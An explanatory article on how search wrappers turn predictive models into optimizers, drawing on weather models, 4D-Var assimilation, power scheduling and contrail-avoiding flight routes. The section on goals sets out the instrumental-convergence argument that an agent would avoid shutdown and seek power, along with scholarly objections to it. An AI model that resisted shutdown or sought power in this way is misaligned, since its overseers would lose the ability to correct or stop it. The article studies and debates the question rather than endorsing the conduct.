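# Epistemic and Interventional Objectives in Optimizers Built Around Predictive Models

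## Predictors, and what an optimizer adds to them

A predictive model takes a description of a situation and estimates what will follow. Models of weather and electricity demand do this. Some AI researchers hope that very capable systems could also be limited to prediction, because a system that only predicts need not have goals of its own. The interviewer Rob Wiblin, in notes to an April 2026 conversation with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes a "predictor" with no goals and likens it to a weather model that does not care what the weather is.

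People rarely want a forecast for its own sake. Someone with a good model of the weather or the power grid will soon ask which choice leads to the best forecast, and a computer can answer by trying many choices. In a transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin raises an old objection to Bengio's plans, that a harmless predictor becomes an agent if it is asked how likely each action is to achieve a goal and the action with the highest probability is then taken. Bengio agrees that one can build an agent this way, but argues that the training method behind his proposed "Scientist AI" would keep it safe.

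In an optimizer built around a predictive model, the model is the predictor and the search procedure around it is the wrapper. The wrapper calls the predictor repeatedly and keeps the candidate with the best score. Weather models are a good test case for what the wrapper contributes because hardly anyone suspects them of having aims, so any goal in the combined system most likely came from the search. Researchers have also used them in very different searches, some to find the true state of the atmosphere and others to find a way to change it.

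### A weather model from the outside

Forecasting centers have traditionally solved the equations of physics on supercomputers. A machine-learned model instead forecasts with a neural network, a large function whose adjustable numbers (its weights) come from training on past weather. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential example from Google DeepMind. The model takes the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state contains about 235 million numbers, which give temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at just over a million grid points, with many of these quantities given at 37 heights.

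Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write the step that most such models learn as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, which outputs the change to add to the current state. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds the predicted state back in as input. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in forty passes, which take under a minute in total on one specialized processor.

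GraphCast was trained on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Training gives the network a recorded state, compares its output with the state that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. The comparison covered a single six-hour step early in training and twelve consecutive steps, or three days, by the end. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson describe the same pattern in ECMWF's own models, which are trained to step from one recorded state to the next and then forecast by stepping onward from their own output.

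The remark about not caring is about this score. The score for a forecast of a hurricane over Miami depends on whether the hurricane arrives, not on whether anyone would welcome it. The characteristic fault of these models, a tendency to blur sharp features, also has a statistical origin. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two possibilities, and the models are trained to minimize that error. Newer models use scores that reward a realistic spread of possible outcomes, but those scores also measure agreement with the weather that occurred.

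Learned models are now part of routine weather forecasting. ECMWF has run one, AIFS Single, operationally since February 25, 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington et al., 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). It put a second version into operation on May 12, 2026, alongside an upgrade of its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). On December 4, Snell (2026) reported in *AIFS-SUBS* that a related experimental model now produces forecasts up to six weeks ahead, in 24-hour steps.

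Most of these models still need a starting state, which a forecasting center finds by search, using observations and an earlier forecast. The goal-free weather model in the comparison therefore usually takes its input from a wrapper already.

### What a gradient gives the wrapper

A wrapper could look for good inputs by trial and error, but learned models offer a shortcut because they are differentiable, which means that a small enough change to an input changes the output in proportion, at a rate we can calculate. This rate is a derivative, and the list of derivatives for all the inputs is the gradient. Take a toy model in which tomorrow's temperature is 0.8 times today's plus 3 degrees. An extra degree today adds 0.8 of a degree tomorrow and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of a degree the day after. Multiplying rates along a chain is the chain rule of calculus, and it applies to a neural network because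 the network is a very long chain of simple operations, each with its own rate.

Training already depends on this calculation, to find how each weight affects the error. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), which examines a model that forecasts straight from observations, explains the switch that matters for wrappers: hold the weights fixed and carry the calculation further back, to the inputs. Suppose that each step of a forecast turns state $x_k$ into $x_{k+1}$, and that $J$ is a single number computed from the final state $x_n$, such as the rain over a city. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the starting state is

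$$\nabla_{x_0} J = M_0^{T} M_1^{T} \cdots M_{n-1}^{T}\, \nabla_{x_n} J$$

where $M_k$ is the matrix of derivatives for step $k$, and $T$ marks the transpose. The computer works from right to left. It starts with how the rain depends on the final state, converts that into how the rain depends on the state one step earlier, and continues back to the beginning. One backward pass yields the effect of every input on $J$.

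The alternative would be to change each of GraphCast's 235 million values slightly, one at a time, and rerun the forecast after each change. At a minute a run, that would occupy one processor for about 450 years. For physics-based models, meteorologists have long avoided this with a companion program called an adjoint, which calculates the derivatives, but adjoints take a lot of work to write and maintain. Neural forecasters don't need a separately written adjoint because they are, as Beucler and colleagues put it, "differentiable by construction".

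A gradient describes the model it is computed through, and the atmosphere only indirectly. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) calculated how the planet's radiation balance responds to sea surface temperature in a learned model called cBottle. This took hours on a graphics processor, while a physics-based model can need weeks on a supercomputer. The gradients agreed well with small changes in cBottle's own output, but over the Pacific they were ten to a hundred times larger than in the earlier work the team compared them with. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that gradients through their atmospheric model deteriorated beyond 14 days and failed by about 28 to 30 days, because weather is chaotic and small differences in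 it grow exponentially.

### The four parts of a wrapped system

A wrapped system adds a free variable, an objective and a search method to the predictor. The free variable is the quantity the wrapper may change while everything else stays fixed. The objective is the rule that turns a predicted result into a score. The search method determines which candidate to try next.

With a gradient in hand, the search method can be one line of arithmetic that the computer repeats many times. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, who adjust the starting state of GraphCast to fit recorded weather, write it as

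$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the candidate on round $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is a score to make as small as possible, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Other methods never look inside the predictor. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) concerns searches of this sort around a conventional weather model: the computer proposes a change to the atmosphere, runs the forecast, reads off the rain and proposes another change.

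The table below fills in the parts for three tasks. The details for estimating today's atmosphere follow ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), and those for power plants follow *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026). The rainfall example comes from *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026), whose experiments were all in simulation.

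| Task | Predictor | Free variable | Objective | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate today's atmosphere | A short-range weather forecast | The state from which the forecast starts | Agreement with observations and with the previous forecast | Gradient descent |
| Schedule power plants | A forecast of electricity demand | Which plants run, and how much each produces | Low cost, with penalties for unmet demand | A trained policy picks the plants, then a linear program sets their output |
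| Reduce a storm's rainfall | GenCast, a learned weather model | A change to temperature and wind | Little forecast rain in a target region | Gradients that steer the forecast as GenCast generates it |

Agreement with observations is an epistemic objective, which scores how well a candidate description of the world fits the evidence. Cost and rainfall are interventional objectives, which score the desirability of a candidate action's predicted result. Little else has to differ between the two kinds of optimization. Estimating the state of the atmosphere and suppressing rain both involve varying an atmospheric state, running a weather model forward and following a gradient, so a programmer could reuse much of the code from one task in the other.

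### Goals, and why they cause concern

A system is goal-directed if it selects its behavior because of the outcomes it predicts that behavior will produce. GraphCast computes its forecast from its weights and the weather states it receives, without considering whether the forecast will lead a mayor to evacuate a town. A scheduling program, by contrast, raises a power plant's output because the predicted result has a low cost and leaves nobody without power. It would choose differently if the prediction were different.

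*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. In Tarsney's example of how an agent comes about, which is close to a wrapper, a larger program takes an objective from a user, has a language model draw up a plan, carries the plan out and updates it as feedback arrives. The language model is not much of an agent on its own, but it becomes part of one when the program uses it this way.

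*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioral tests and inspections of a system's inner workings both face problems in defining what counts as a goal. This objection is strongest when the supposed goal is somewhere inside a trained network. A wrapper's objective is usually a formula in the program that anyone can read, so the remaining problem is the narrower one of deciding whether that formula amounts to a goal.

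The answer matters more as systems become more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may look competent and even helpful, because good behavior can serve those goals too. A system may also pursue instrumental subgoals, which are useful for achieving other goals. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few such subgoals serve almost any final goal. For example, a machine cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps with that goal and nearly every other. Resources and information are also useful for most goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that programmers don't have to add these drives deliberately, and that the argument does not cover every AI system.

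Researchers disagree about how far capable agents would act on such subgoals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals, but denies that this shows agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, because they care about other things too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about shutdown, arguing that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Tarsney uses a formal model of choice to defend a weaker version of instrumental convergence. In the model, power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals.

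Thorstad's reply is less reassuring about a simple wrapper than about a person, because a search that minimizes cost takes no account of moral objections to a saving unless someone writes them into the score. But if the search only sets the output of ten power plants, none of its options amounts to resisting shutdown, however useful that might be.

A wrapper may reintroduce a goal that the predictor lacks, depending on what the wrapper searches for. A search over actions seems to do so. A search for an estimate of this morning's atmosphere is harder to classify. The estimate cannot change what the atmosphere was, but the search still keeps a candidate because of what the predictor derives from it, which is close to the definition of goal-directedness.

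## Searching for the past state that fits the observations

Most global forecasting centers estimate the state of the atmosphere with a search called four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var. Data assimilation estimates a system's state by combining observations with a model's forecast. The fourth dimension is time, because the method uses observations from across a period called the window. Bonavita and Lean (2021), in *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction*, say that the method was introduced into meteorology in the mid-1980s and that a typical window is 6 to 12 hours.

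The search is necessary because even tens of millions of observations a day leave gaps in the starting state (Dance, 2025). Many observations are also indirect. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues explain in *From space to forecast* that satellites detect radiation, from which meteorologists have to infer temperature and humidity.

Working out a state directly from measurements is hard. But given a complete state, a computer can fairly easily run the model forward and calculate what each instrument should have measured. 4D-Var uses this forward calculation to search for the starting state from which the model best reproduces the measurements.

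### One round of the search

1. Guess the state at the start of the window. The usual first guess is a short forecast from the previous estimate.
2. Run the model forward through the window.
3. At each observation time, calculate what the instruments would have measured if the model's state were correct, and subtract this from what they did measure.
4. Carry the mismatches backward through the model to find the gradient of the total mismatch with respect to the starting state.
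5. Adjust the starting state slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and go back to step 2.

The computer stops when further adjustments bring no improvement, or after a fixed number of rounds. Meteorologists call the final state the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

Step 4 is the backward calculation that finds how rain over a city depends on an earlier state, but with mismatches entering at many times. Bannister (2001), in *DARC Technical Report No. 2*, describes how to handle them together. The computer carries the mismatch at the last observation time back to the time before, adds the mismatch there, and carries the sum back again. One backward run therefore covers every observation in the window.

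### The cost function

The total mismatch is a single number, the cost, which the search makes as small as possible. For a starting state $x_0$ it is

$$J(x_0) = (x_0 - x_b)^T B^{-1} (x_0 - x_b) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(y_k - H(x_k)\big)^T R_k^{-1} \big(y_k - H(x_k)\big)$$

Many texts put a factor of one half in front of each term, which doesn't move the minimum. The model produces each later state from the one before, so $x_0$ determines all of them and is the only free variable. This version of the method treats the model as perfect within the window, and the fitted state can compensate for the model's errors.

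The first term, called the background term, grows as the candidate moves away from the background $x_b$, the earlier forecast of the starting state. Without this term, a short window often leaves the answer undetermined, because the state contains more numbers than there are reliable observations, and many states would fit equally well.

The second term compares the candidate with the observations. The vector $y_k$ contains the measurements at time $k$, and the observation operator $H$ converts a model state into predicted measurements. To predict a thermometer reading, $H$ may only need to interpolate between grid points, while for a satellite measurement it calculates how radiation passes through the air.

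$B$ and $R_k$ are error covariance matrices, which describe the typical size of the errors in the background and the observations and how those errors are correlated. The diagonal entries are variances, or expected squared errors. Because the formula uses the inverse of each matrix, a mismatch with a precise instrument adds more to the formula's value than an equal mismatch with an imprecise one.

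The off-diagonal entries of $B$ let an observation in one place correct the estimate in another. Suppose forecast errors in two neighboring towns have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. If a thermometer reading in one town raises the estimate there by 2 degrees, the estimate for the other town, which has no thermometer, rises by 1 degree. $B$ links different quantities in the same way, so a pressure reading can correct the wind estimate.

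No center can write $B$ out in full. For a state of ten million numbers, it would have 100 trillion entries, and the errors can't be calculated exactly because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere. So centers use simplified versions. Bannister (2017), in *A review of operational methods of variational and ensemble-variational data assimilation*, warns that an incorrect $B$ can make the analysis worse than the forecast it was meant to improve.

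If errors from different sources are independent, and all the errors follow bell curves centered on zero, the state with the lowest cost is the most probable state given the forecast and the observations. The cost function is therefore an epistemic objective in a strict sense.

### An example with one number

Suppose that the state is a single number, $x$, and that the model doubles it. The background value is 10, with a variance of 1. An instrument then measures the doubled value as 24, with a variance of 4. The cost is

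$$J(x) = (x - 10)^2 + \frac{(24 - 2x)^2}{4}$$

A guess of 10 matches the background but predicts a measurement of 20, so the cost is 0 + 16/4 = 4. A guess of 12 predicts the measurement exactly but is 2 away from the background, so the cost is also 4. Setting the derivative, $2(x - 10) - (24 - 2x)$, to zero gives the minimum at $x = 11$, where the fitted later value is 22 and the cost is 2.

The answer is halfway between 10 and 12 because the two sources are equally informative about $x$. The instrument has a typical error of 2, but the model doubles its input, so this corresponds to an error of 1 in $x$. The measurement alone would therefore give $x$ as 12 with a variance of 1, the same variance as the background. A better instrument, with an error variance of 1, would move the answer to 11.6.

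A computer running 4D-Var would approach 11 in steps. At the first guess of 10, the measurement exceeds the prediction by 4. Dividing by the variance gives 1, and carrying this back through the doubling multiplies it by 2. Differentiating the squared mismatch gives another factor of 2, so the cost falls at a rate of 4 per unit of $x$. With a step size of 0.1, the next three guesses are 10.4, 10.64 and 10.784. Each step removes 40 percent of the remaining distance.

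The doubling also shows why later observations can be so informative. If the same instrument measured after three doublings, its typical error of 2 would mean an error of only 0.25 in $x$. The background would then contribute one seventeenth of the weight in the answer, and leaving it out would hardly matter. Small differences between atmospheric states also grow with time, although much less regularly.

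### Three months of weather from surface pressure

Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues tested this idea on real weather in *Long-Window 4DVar for Reanalysis Using a Differentiable Weather Model* (August 2026). They left out the background term and used windows of two to seven days. They had some reason to expect these windows to be long enough. In *Long Window 4D-Var*, Fisher and Auvinen had run two copies of ECMWF's system, withheld satellite data from one for two weeks, and then given both the same observations. The copies became effectively indistinguishable after about three days, so older information no longer made a difference.

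The predictor was NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. It calculates large-scale air movements from the equations of physics and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as cloud formation. Gradients can pass through both parts. Hakim's team used a coarse version, with grid points about 300 kilometers apart at the equator.

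The only atmospheric observations were 6,000 to 12,000 surface pressure readings every three hours from land stations, ships and buoys. Sea surface temperatures and sea ice came from ERA5. The pressure data are sparse, but useful because barometer readings go back much further than satellites or weather balloons. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, a reconstruction led by the US agency NOAA, uses them to estimate the weather as far back as 1806. Its third version assimilated the same pressure readings for the test period, so the team could compare the two directly.

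Each search ran for 50 rounds. The team then ran a six-hour forecast from the result and used it as the first guess for the next window, which began six hours later. They repeated this 360 times, covering three months from January 1, 2015. With a four-day window, each round took four to five seconds on one graphics processor, or about a day of computing for all three months.

The team measured errors in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometers up. Maps of this height show the large-scale weather pattern. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference from ERA5 over the Northern Hemisphere, north of 20 degrees latitude.

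| Estimate | Observations that inform it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Twentieth Century Reanalysis | Earlier and current | 23.92 m |
| Four-day window, 24 hours after its start | Earlier, current and later | 10.65 m |
| Four-day window, at its end | Earlier and current | 14.7 m |

The 10.65-meter error is 55 percent below that of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis. ERA5 draws on satellites, balloons and aircraft, so coming this close to it with barometers alone means the model's dynamics carried much information upward from the surface. Winds were also closer to ERA5 throughout the lower atmosphere.

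Part of this advantage comes from hindsight, because an estimate for 24 hours into the window benefits from three further days of observations. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis uses an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many forecasts at once and corrects them as each batch of observations arrives, without using later ones. The comparison is therefore fairer at the end of the window, where the error was still 38 percent lower even though NeuralGCM's grid was much coarser.

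Running for three months without breaking down was notable because errors can build up when each estimate feeds into the next. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, 2024) combined several learned models with an ensemble Kalman filter and surface pressure readings. GraphCast, two other purely learned models and a version of NeuralGCM without random inputs all became unstable within four weeks. This version of NeuralGCM had a finer grid than the one in the 2026 study, so the two experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the change of method.

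Accuracy declined when the window was longer than four days, although even the seven-day window was more accurate than the Twentieth Century Reanalysis. A longer window adds evidence, but it also gives the model's errors more time to grow. Hakim and colleagues suspect these errors were partly responsible for the decline. They also suggest the search may have concentrated on large mismatches late in the window at the expense of earlier ones.

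The comparison with ERA5 probably favors NeuralGCM a little. Kochkov and colleagues trained the coarse version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, which includes the test months, whereas the Twentieth Century Reanalysis uses a physics-based model. Training on the test months may not matter much, since a finer version trained on data through 2017 showed no clear rise in error over the next five years. It is harder to rule out that NeuralGCM learned some of ERA5's systematic errors, which would count as accuracy in this comparison.

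A better fit to the readings did not always mean a better estimate of the starting state, either. Without a background term, the search could add brief disturbances to the starting state that improved the fit to the first few readings and then died away. To discourage this, the team added a penalty for rapid change in the model's first time step. When they made the penalty ten times weaker, the typical mismatch with the first pressure readings fell from 1.01 to 0.96 hectopascals, but the 500-hectopascal heights at the start of the window became less accurate.

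### Training as a search over weights

The same kind of cost function can also describe how a weather model learns. In October 2025, Fan, Xiao and colleagues, in *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting*, started from a version of 4D-Var with two free variables, the starting state $x$ and the model's weights $\theta$:

$$J(x, \theta) = \|x - x_b\|^2_{B^{-1}} + \|\theta - \theta_b\|^2_{\Theta^{-1}} + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|y_i - H(M_{0 \to i}(x, \theta))\|^2_{R_i^{-1}}$$

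Here $\|v\|^2_{A^{-1}}$ is short for $v^T A^{-1} v$, and $M_{0 \to i}$ runs the model from the start to time $i$. The middle term is a background term for the weights, with prior values $\theta_b$ and covariance $\Theta$. Common factors of one half are again left out.

Ordinary training follows from three simplifications. It treats the recorded starting state as exact, which removes the first term and leaves only the weights to vary. It begins with random weights and no prior opinion about their values, which removes the second. Finally, it uses complete states from a reanalysis as the observations, so it needs no observation operator. What remains is

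$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|x_{a,i} - M_{0 \to i}(x_{a,0}, \theta)\|^2_{A_i^{-1}}$$

where $x_{a,i}$ is the reanalysis state at time $i$ and $A_i$ describes its errors. If $A_i$ has entries only on its diagonal, this is the weighted squared error that developers commonly use to train models such as GraphCast. Fan and colleagues argue that leaving out the other entries, which relate errors in different quantities and places, contributes to blurry and physically unrealistic forecasts.

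Fixing the input at 10 and letting the multiplier $w$ vary turns the one-number example into training. With no prior on $w$, the best fit to the measurement of 24 is $w = 2.4$. The mismatch that earlier changed the state now changes the model. But the multiplier also has to work for other inputs. If a second case has an input of 5 and a measurement of 10, with the same variance, the best value for both cases together is $w = 2.32$, which fits neither exactly.

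Fitted weights have to work beyond the data they were fitted to, which is the main practical difference between fitting weights and fitting a state. In *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) used 4D-Var at ECMWF to train a neural network that corrects a physics-based weather model. In one experiment, they fixed the starting states and fitted the weights to 48-hour windows in chronological order. Some forecast errors fell by more than 10 percent during training, but the weights had already been fitted to observations from nearly the first two days of those forecasts. The corrected model's forecasts for the following year got worse as training went on. Forecasts for that year improved consistently when the team instead drew windows in random order and averaged the resulting changes to the weights.

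The two searches also use each other's results. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) note in *DAMBench* that ECMWF produced ERA5 with 4D-Var, so NeuralGCM's training data came from earlier searches over states. Hakim and colleagues then used the trained model in another such search. If keeping the best-fitting candidate were enough to make 4D-Var goal-directed, training an ordinary weather model would be goal-directed too.

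### What the search cannot change

The observations are constants in every version of the cost function, so the search can reduce the mismatch between predictions and observations only by changing the estimate of the past state. In the example, changing $x$ from 10 to 11 raises the predicted measurement from 20 to 22, but the instrument's reading remains 24.

Hakim's team adjusted atmospheric states from early 2015 more than eleven years later, running 50 rounds of adjustment for each of 360 analyses, or about 18,000 rounds in total. Their program rejected readings that differed from the prediction by more than four times the expected error, but it could not change the pressure a barometer showed in 2015.

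The same is true at a forecasting center, where the window may have closed only hours earlier. Bannister remarks that once the observations exist, the weather they describe has already happened. If a hurricane was over Miami this morning, a candidate state without it does not help the city and fits the observations badly.

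## Searching for actions that change the outcome

A grid operator can decide how many power plants to run tonight, and an airline can choose a flight's altitude, but neither can change where a hurricane was this morning. The forecasts the predictor has to make for such decisions depend on whether the decisions affect the weather.

Switching on a gas plant doesn't change tomorrow's wind, so a grid operator can run the weather model once and use the same forecast to compare thousands of plant schedules with a separate cost model. A search over cloud-seeding plans has to rerun the weather model for each plan, with the effect of the seeding included, because seeding is meant to change the weather.

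For decisions that leave the weather alone, Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, use a rule that amounts to

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(x)}\,[c(a, y)]$$

Here $x$ is the information given to the predictor, $F(x)$ is its forecast, which assigns probabilities to the outcomes $y$, and $c(a, y)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ if $y$ happens. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average cost over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and $\arg\min$ gives the action with the lowest average. If the action is an intervention in the weather, the forecast also depends on the action, so $F(x)$ becomes $F(x, a)$. This makes prediction much harder, because the predictor now has to be right about weather that would occur only if someone intervened.

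### How much power to commit

Suppose that a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour tomorrow and that its wind farm will supply either 60 or 20. The operator has to find the other 40 or 80 MW. Power committed today costs $30 per megawatt-hour, and the operator pays for it even if the wind makes it unnecessary. Emergency power, which covers any shortfall on the day, costs $100. If $q$ is the commitment in megawatts and $p$ is the probability of low wind, the expected cost in dollars is

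$$C(q) = 30q + 100\,\big[\,p \max(0, 80 - q) + (1 - p)\max(0, 40 - q)\,\big]$$

| Commitment | Expected cost, 50% chance of low wind | Expected cost, 20% chance of low wind |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | $3,200 | $2,000 |
| 60 MW | $2,800 | $2,200 |
| 80 MW | $2,400 | $2,400 |

The cheapest commitment is 80 MW when the chance of low wind is 50 percent and 40 MW when it is 20 percent. The town will need the first 40 MW whether or not the wind is low, so buying them at the lower price saves money. Each further megawatt costs $30 and saves $100 if the wind is low, so the best commitment jumps from 40 to 80 MW when the chance of low wind rises above 30 percent.

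An operator who relied on a forecast of the average wind power would commit too little power. With even odds, the average is 40 MW, which suggests committing 60 MW. That costs $400 more than committing 80 MW, because a shortage is much more expensive than a surplus.

The 30 percent threshold comes entirely from the two prices. If emergency power cost $50, the threshold would be 60 percent, and an operator with the same 50 percent forecast would commit only 40 MW. Because the forecast supplies only probabilities and the aim comes from the cost function, a saboteur who wanted the town to pay as much as possible could use the same forecast. The saboteur would commit nothing, for an expected bill of $6,000 at the original prices.

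Learned weather models can supply forecasts for this kind of calculation. For example, *Operational Wind Speed Forecasts for Chile’s Electric Grid* (2024) describes a *GraphCast*-based model whose forecasts are designed as input for the grid operator's scheduling programs.

Brown, Yu and colleagues, in *Assessing Power System and Market Volatility During Heat Waves*, simulated the full sequence from weather forecast to generator schedule for the western United States during the heat wave of September 5, 2024. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, produced a set of possible forecasts for the day, each in under two minutes. Other models converted the weather into solar output, wind output and electricity demand. An optimizer then decided which of the simulated grid's 4,445 generators to switch on and how much each should produce, minimizing operating costs within limits such as power line capacity.

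The forecasts differed by up to 4 gigawatts in wind generation and nearly 3 gigawatts in peak demand. These differences compounded because the forecasts with higher demand also tended to have less wind. In one area, average prices varied by as much as 70 percent. The study was a simulation, and no power plant followed its schedules, but as in the town, the weather affects the schedule without being affected by it.

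### When costs get into the forecast

A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. Raeth and Ludwig compared a learned model, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat warnings and wind power. In the wind power task, a supplier promises an amount of power and pays a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig found that statistical scores didn't reliably predict how well a model would do on the decisions, and that the better model could differ even between similar decisions.

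In the town example, a forecast error costs money only when the forecast and the true chance of low wind fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the forecast is 35 percent and the true chance is 45 percent, the operator still commits 80 MW and loses nothing. If the true chance is instead 25 percent, the error is the same size, but the operator commits 80 MW when 40 MW would have been $200 cheaper on average.

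This has led some researchers to train forecasting models on the cost of the resulting decisions. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) describes such decision-focused training as an established approach and applies it to power dispatch. This kind of training blurs the division between forecast and aim. Suppose the town's forecaster must give a single figure for the wind, and the operator commits whatever is needed to reach 100 MW. With even odds, training on squared error produces a forecast of 40 MW. Training on the bill produces 20 MW, because that figure leads to the cheapest commitment. If the price of emergency power fell to $50, the forecast trained on the bill would rise to 60 MW without any change in the wind.

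People sometimes make the same adjustment by hand. According to *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026), California grid operators may deliberately alter demand forecasts, for example to have more plants ready to change their output quickly. The output of a predictor trained or adjusted this way still looks like a forecast, but we can no longer assume that it was chosen without regard to its effect on the outcome.

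### Planning again as conditions change

Most schedules cover many hours, and a decision in one hour limits the choices in later hours. A battery that discharges at noon may be empty by evening. Forecasts for each hour also improve as it approaches, and a plan fixed a day in advance can't use the better forecasts.

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, deals with both problems by planning ahead and then replanning. *Quantifying EnergyNet performance* (2026) describes a version for local energy networks:

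1. Measure the current state of the network.
2. Use forecasts to plan every decision over the next $H$ time steps, a period called the horizon.
3. Carry out only the decision for the current step.
4. Measure the state that results, move the horizon forward by one step and plan again.

Suppose a battery holds one megawatt-hour. The price is $40 now, and forecasts put it at $70 in an hour and $90 in two hours. With a horizon of one step, the program sells immediately, because later prices don't enter the calculation. With three steps, it plans to wait for the $90. An hour later the price is $60, and the forecast for the following hour has fallen to $50 because a windy front is arriving early, so the program changes its plan and sells at once. This earns $20 more than selling at the start and, if the revised forecast is right, $10 more than following the original plan.

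The program carries out only the beginning of each plan, so errors late in the horizon matter less than they would in a fixed schedule. They can still affect the first decision, as when the $90 forecast kept the battery from selling at $40.

### Rerouting flights around contrails

Contrails are the white trails that form when water vapor freezes onto soot from aircraft engines. In cold, humid air they can persist and spread into clouds that trap heat. An aircraft can often avoid such air by flying a little higher or lower, and several airlines have tried this using forecasts from machine-learning models.

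The predictor in these trials estimates how likely an aircraft is to leave a contrail at each place and altitude. This forecasts the effect of an action, but one flight's route hardly alters the humidity elsewhere. The route planner can therefore treat the forecast as a fixed map and add up the penalties along each path.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative results, from a randomized trial on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe. The team gave ECMWF weather forecasts to a model trained on satellite images of contrails, then multiplied the model's probabilities by an estimate of how much a contrail would warm the planet at that place, season and time of day. The route planner already minimized fuel and other operating costs, and the team added a charge of $50 for warming equivalent to one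 tonne of carbon dioxide. Avoiding 10 tonnes was therefore worth up to $500 in extra fuel and delays. With a charge of zero, the planner would have produced the airline's usual routes from the same weather forecast.

The trial ran from January 15 to May 13, 2025. Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each of up to 28 city pairs to a treatment or control group. Flights counted only if their usual route had forecast warming of at least 10 tonnes, which left 1,232 in the treatment group and 1,172 in the control group. Flight dispatchers, who prepare an airline's flight plans, saw a contrail-avoiding plan for the treatment flights but could choose the usual one. An automated system later matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

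| Flights | Number | Share of distance with an observed contrail | Reduction, adjusted for aircraft type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,172 | 5.9% | |
| Whole treatment group | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Treatment flights that flew the avoiding plan | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% |

The 11.6 percent figure keeps the benefit of randomization, but it includes many flights that made no attempt to avoid contrails, because dispatchers released the avoiding plan for only 190 of the 1,232. The 62.0 percent figure describes flights that followed the plan, but people selected those flights, which could have affected the result. For example, dispatchers said they used the new plans less when they were busy, and difficult weather could both keep them busy and influence contrails.

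To check for this, Sankar and colleagues compared the 112 flights with the usual routes the software had drawn up for them. The forecast implied a reduction of 49.2 percent. This supports a large effect, although it relies on the forecast to estimate what would have happened on those routes, which nobody flew. The 112 flights showed no detectable difference in fuel use from the control group.

Some of the low uptake came from preferences that the planner's score did not include. Dispatchers and crews disliked plans that descended and climbed again mid-flight, and dispatchers sometimes rejected a plan because of turbulence. The score also left out contrails over the eastern Atlantic, because the team set the contrail forecast to zero east of 30 degrees west, where they could not check the results with their satellite.

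Results from simulations are more favorable. In *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* (2025), optimized routes reduced the energy trapped by contrails by about 90 percent and used about 0.3 percent more fuel. The study found the forecasts stable enough to plan a flight up to two days ahead, but notes that stability is not evidence of accuracy.

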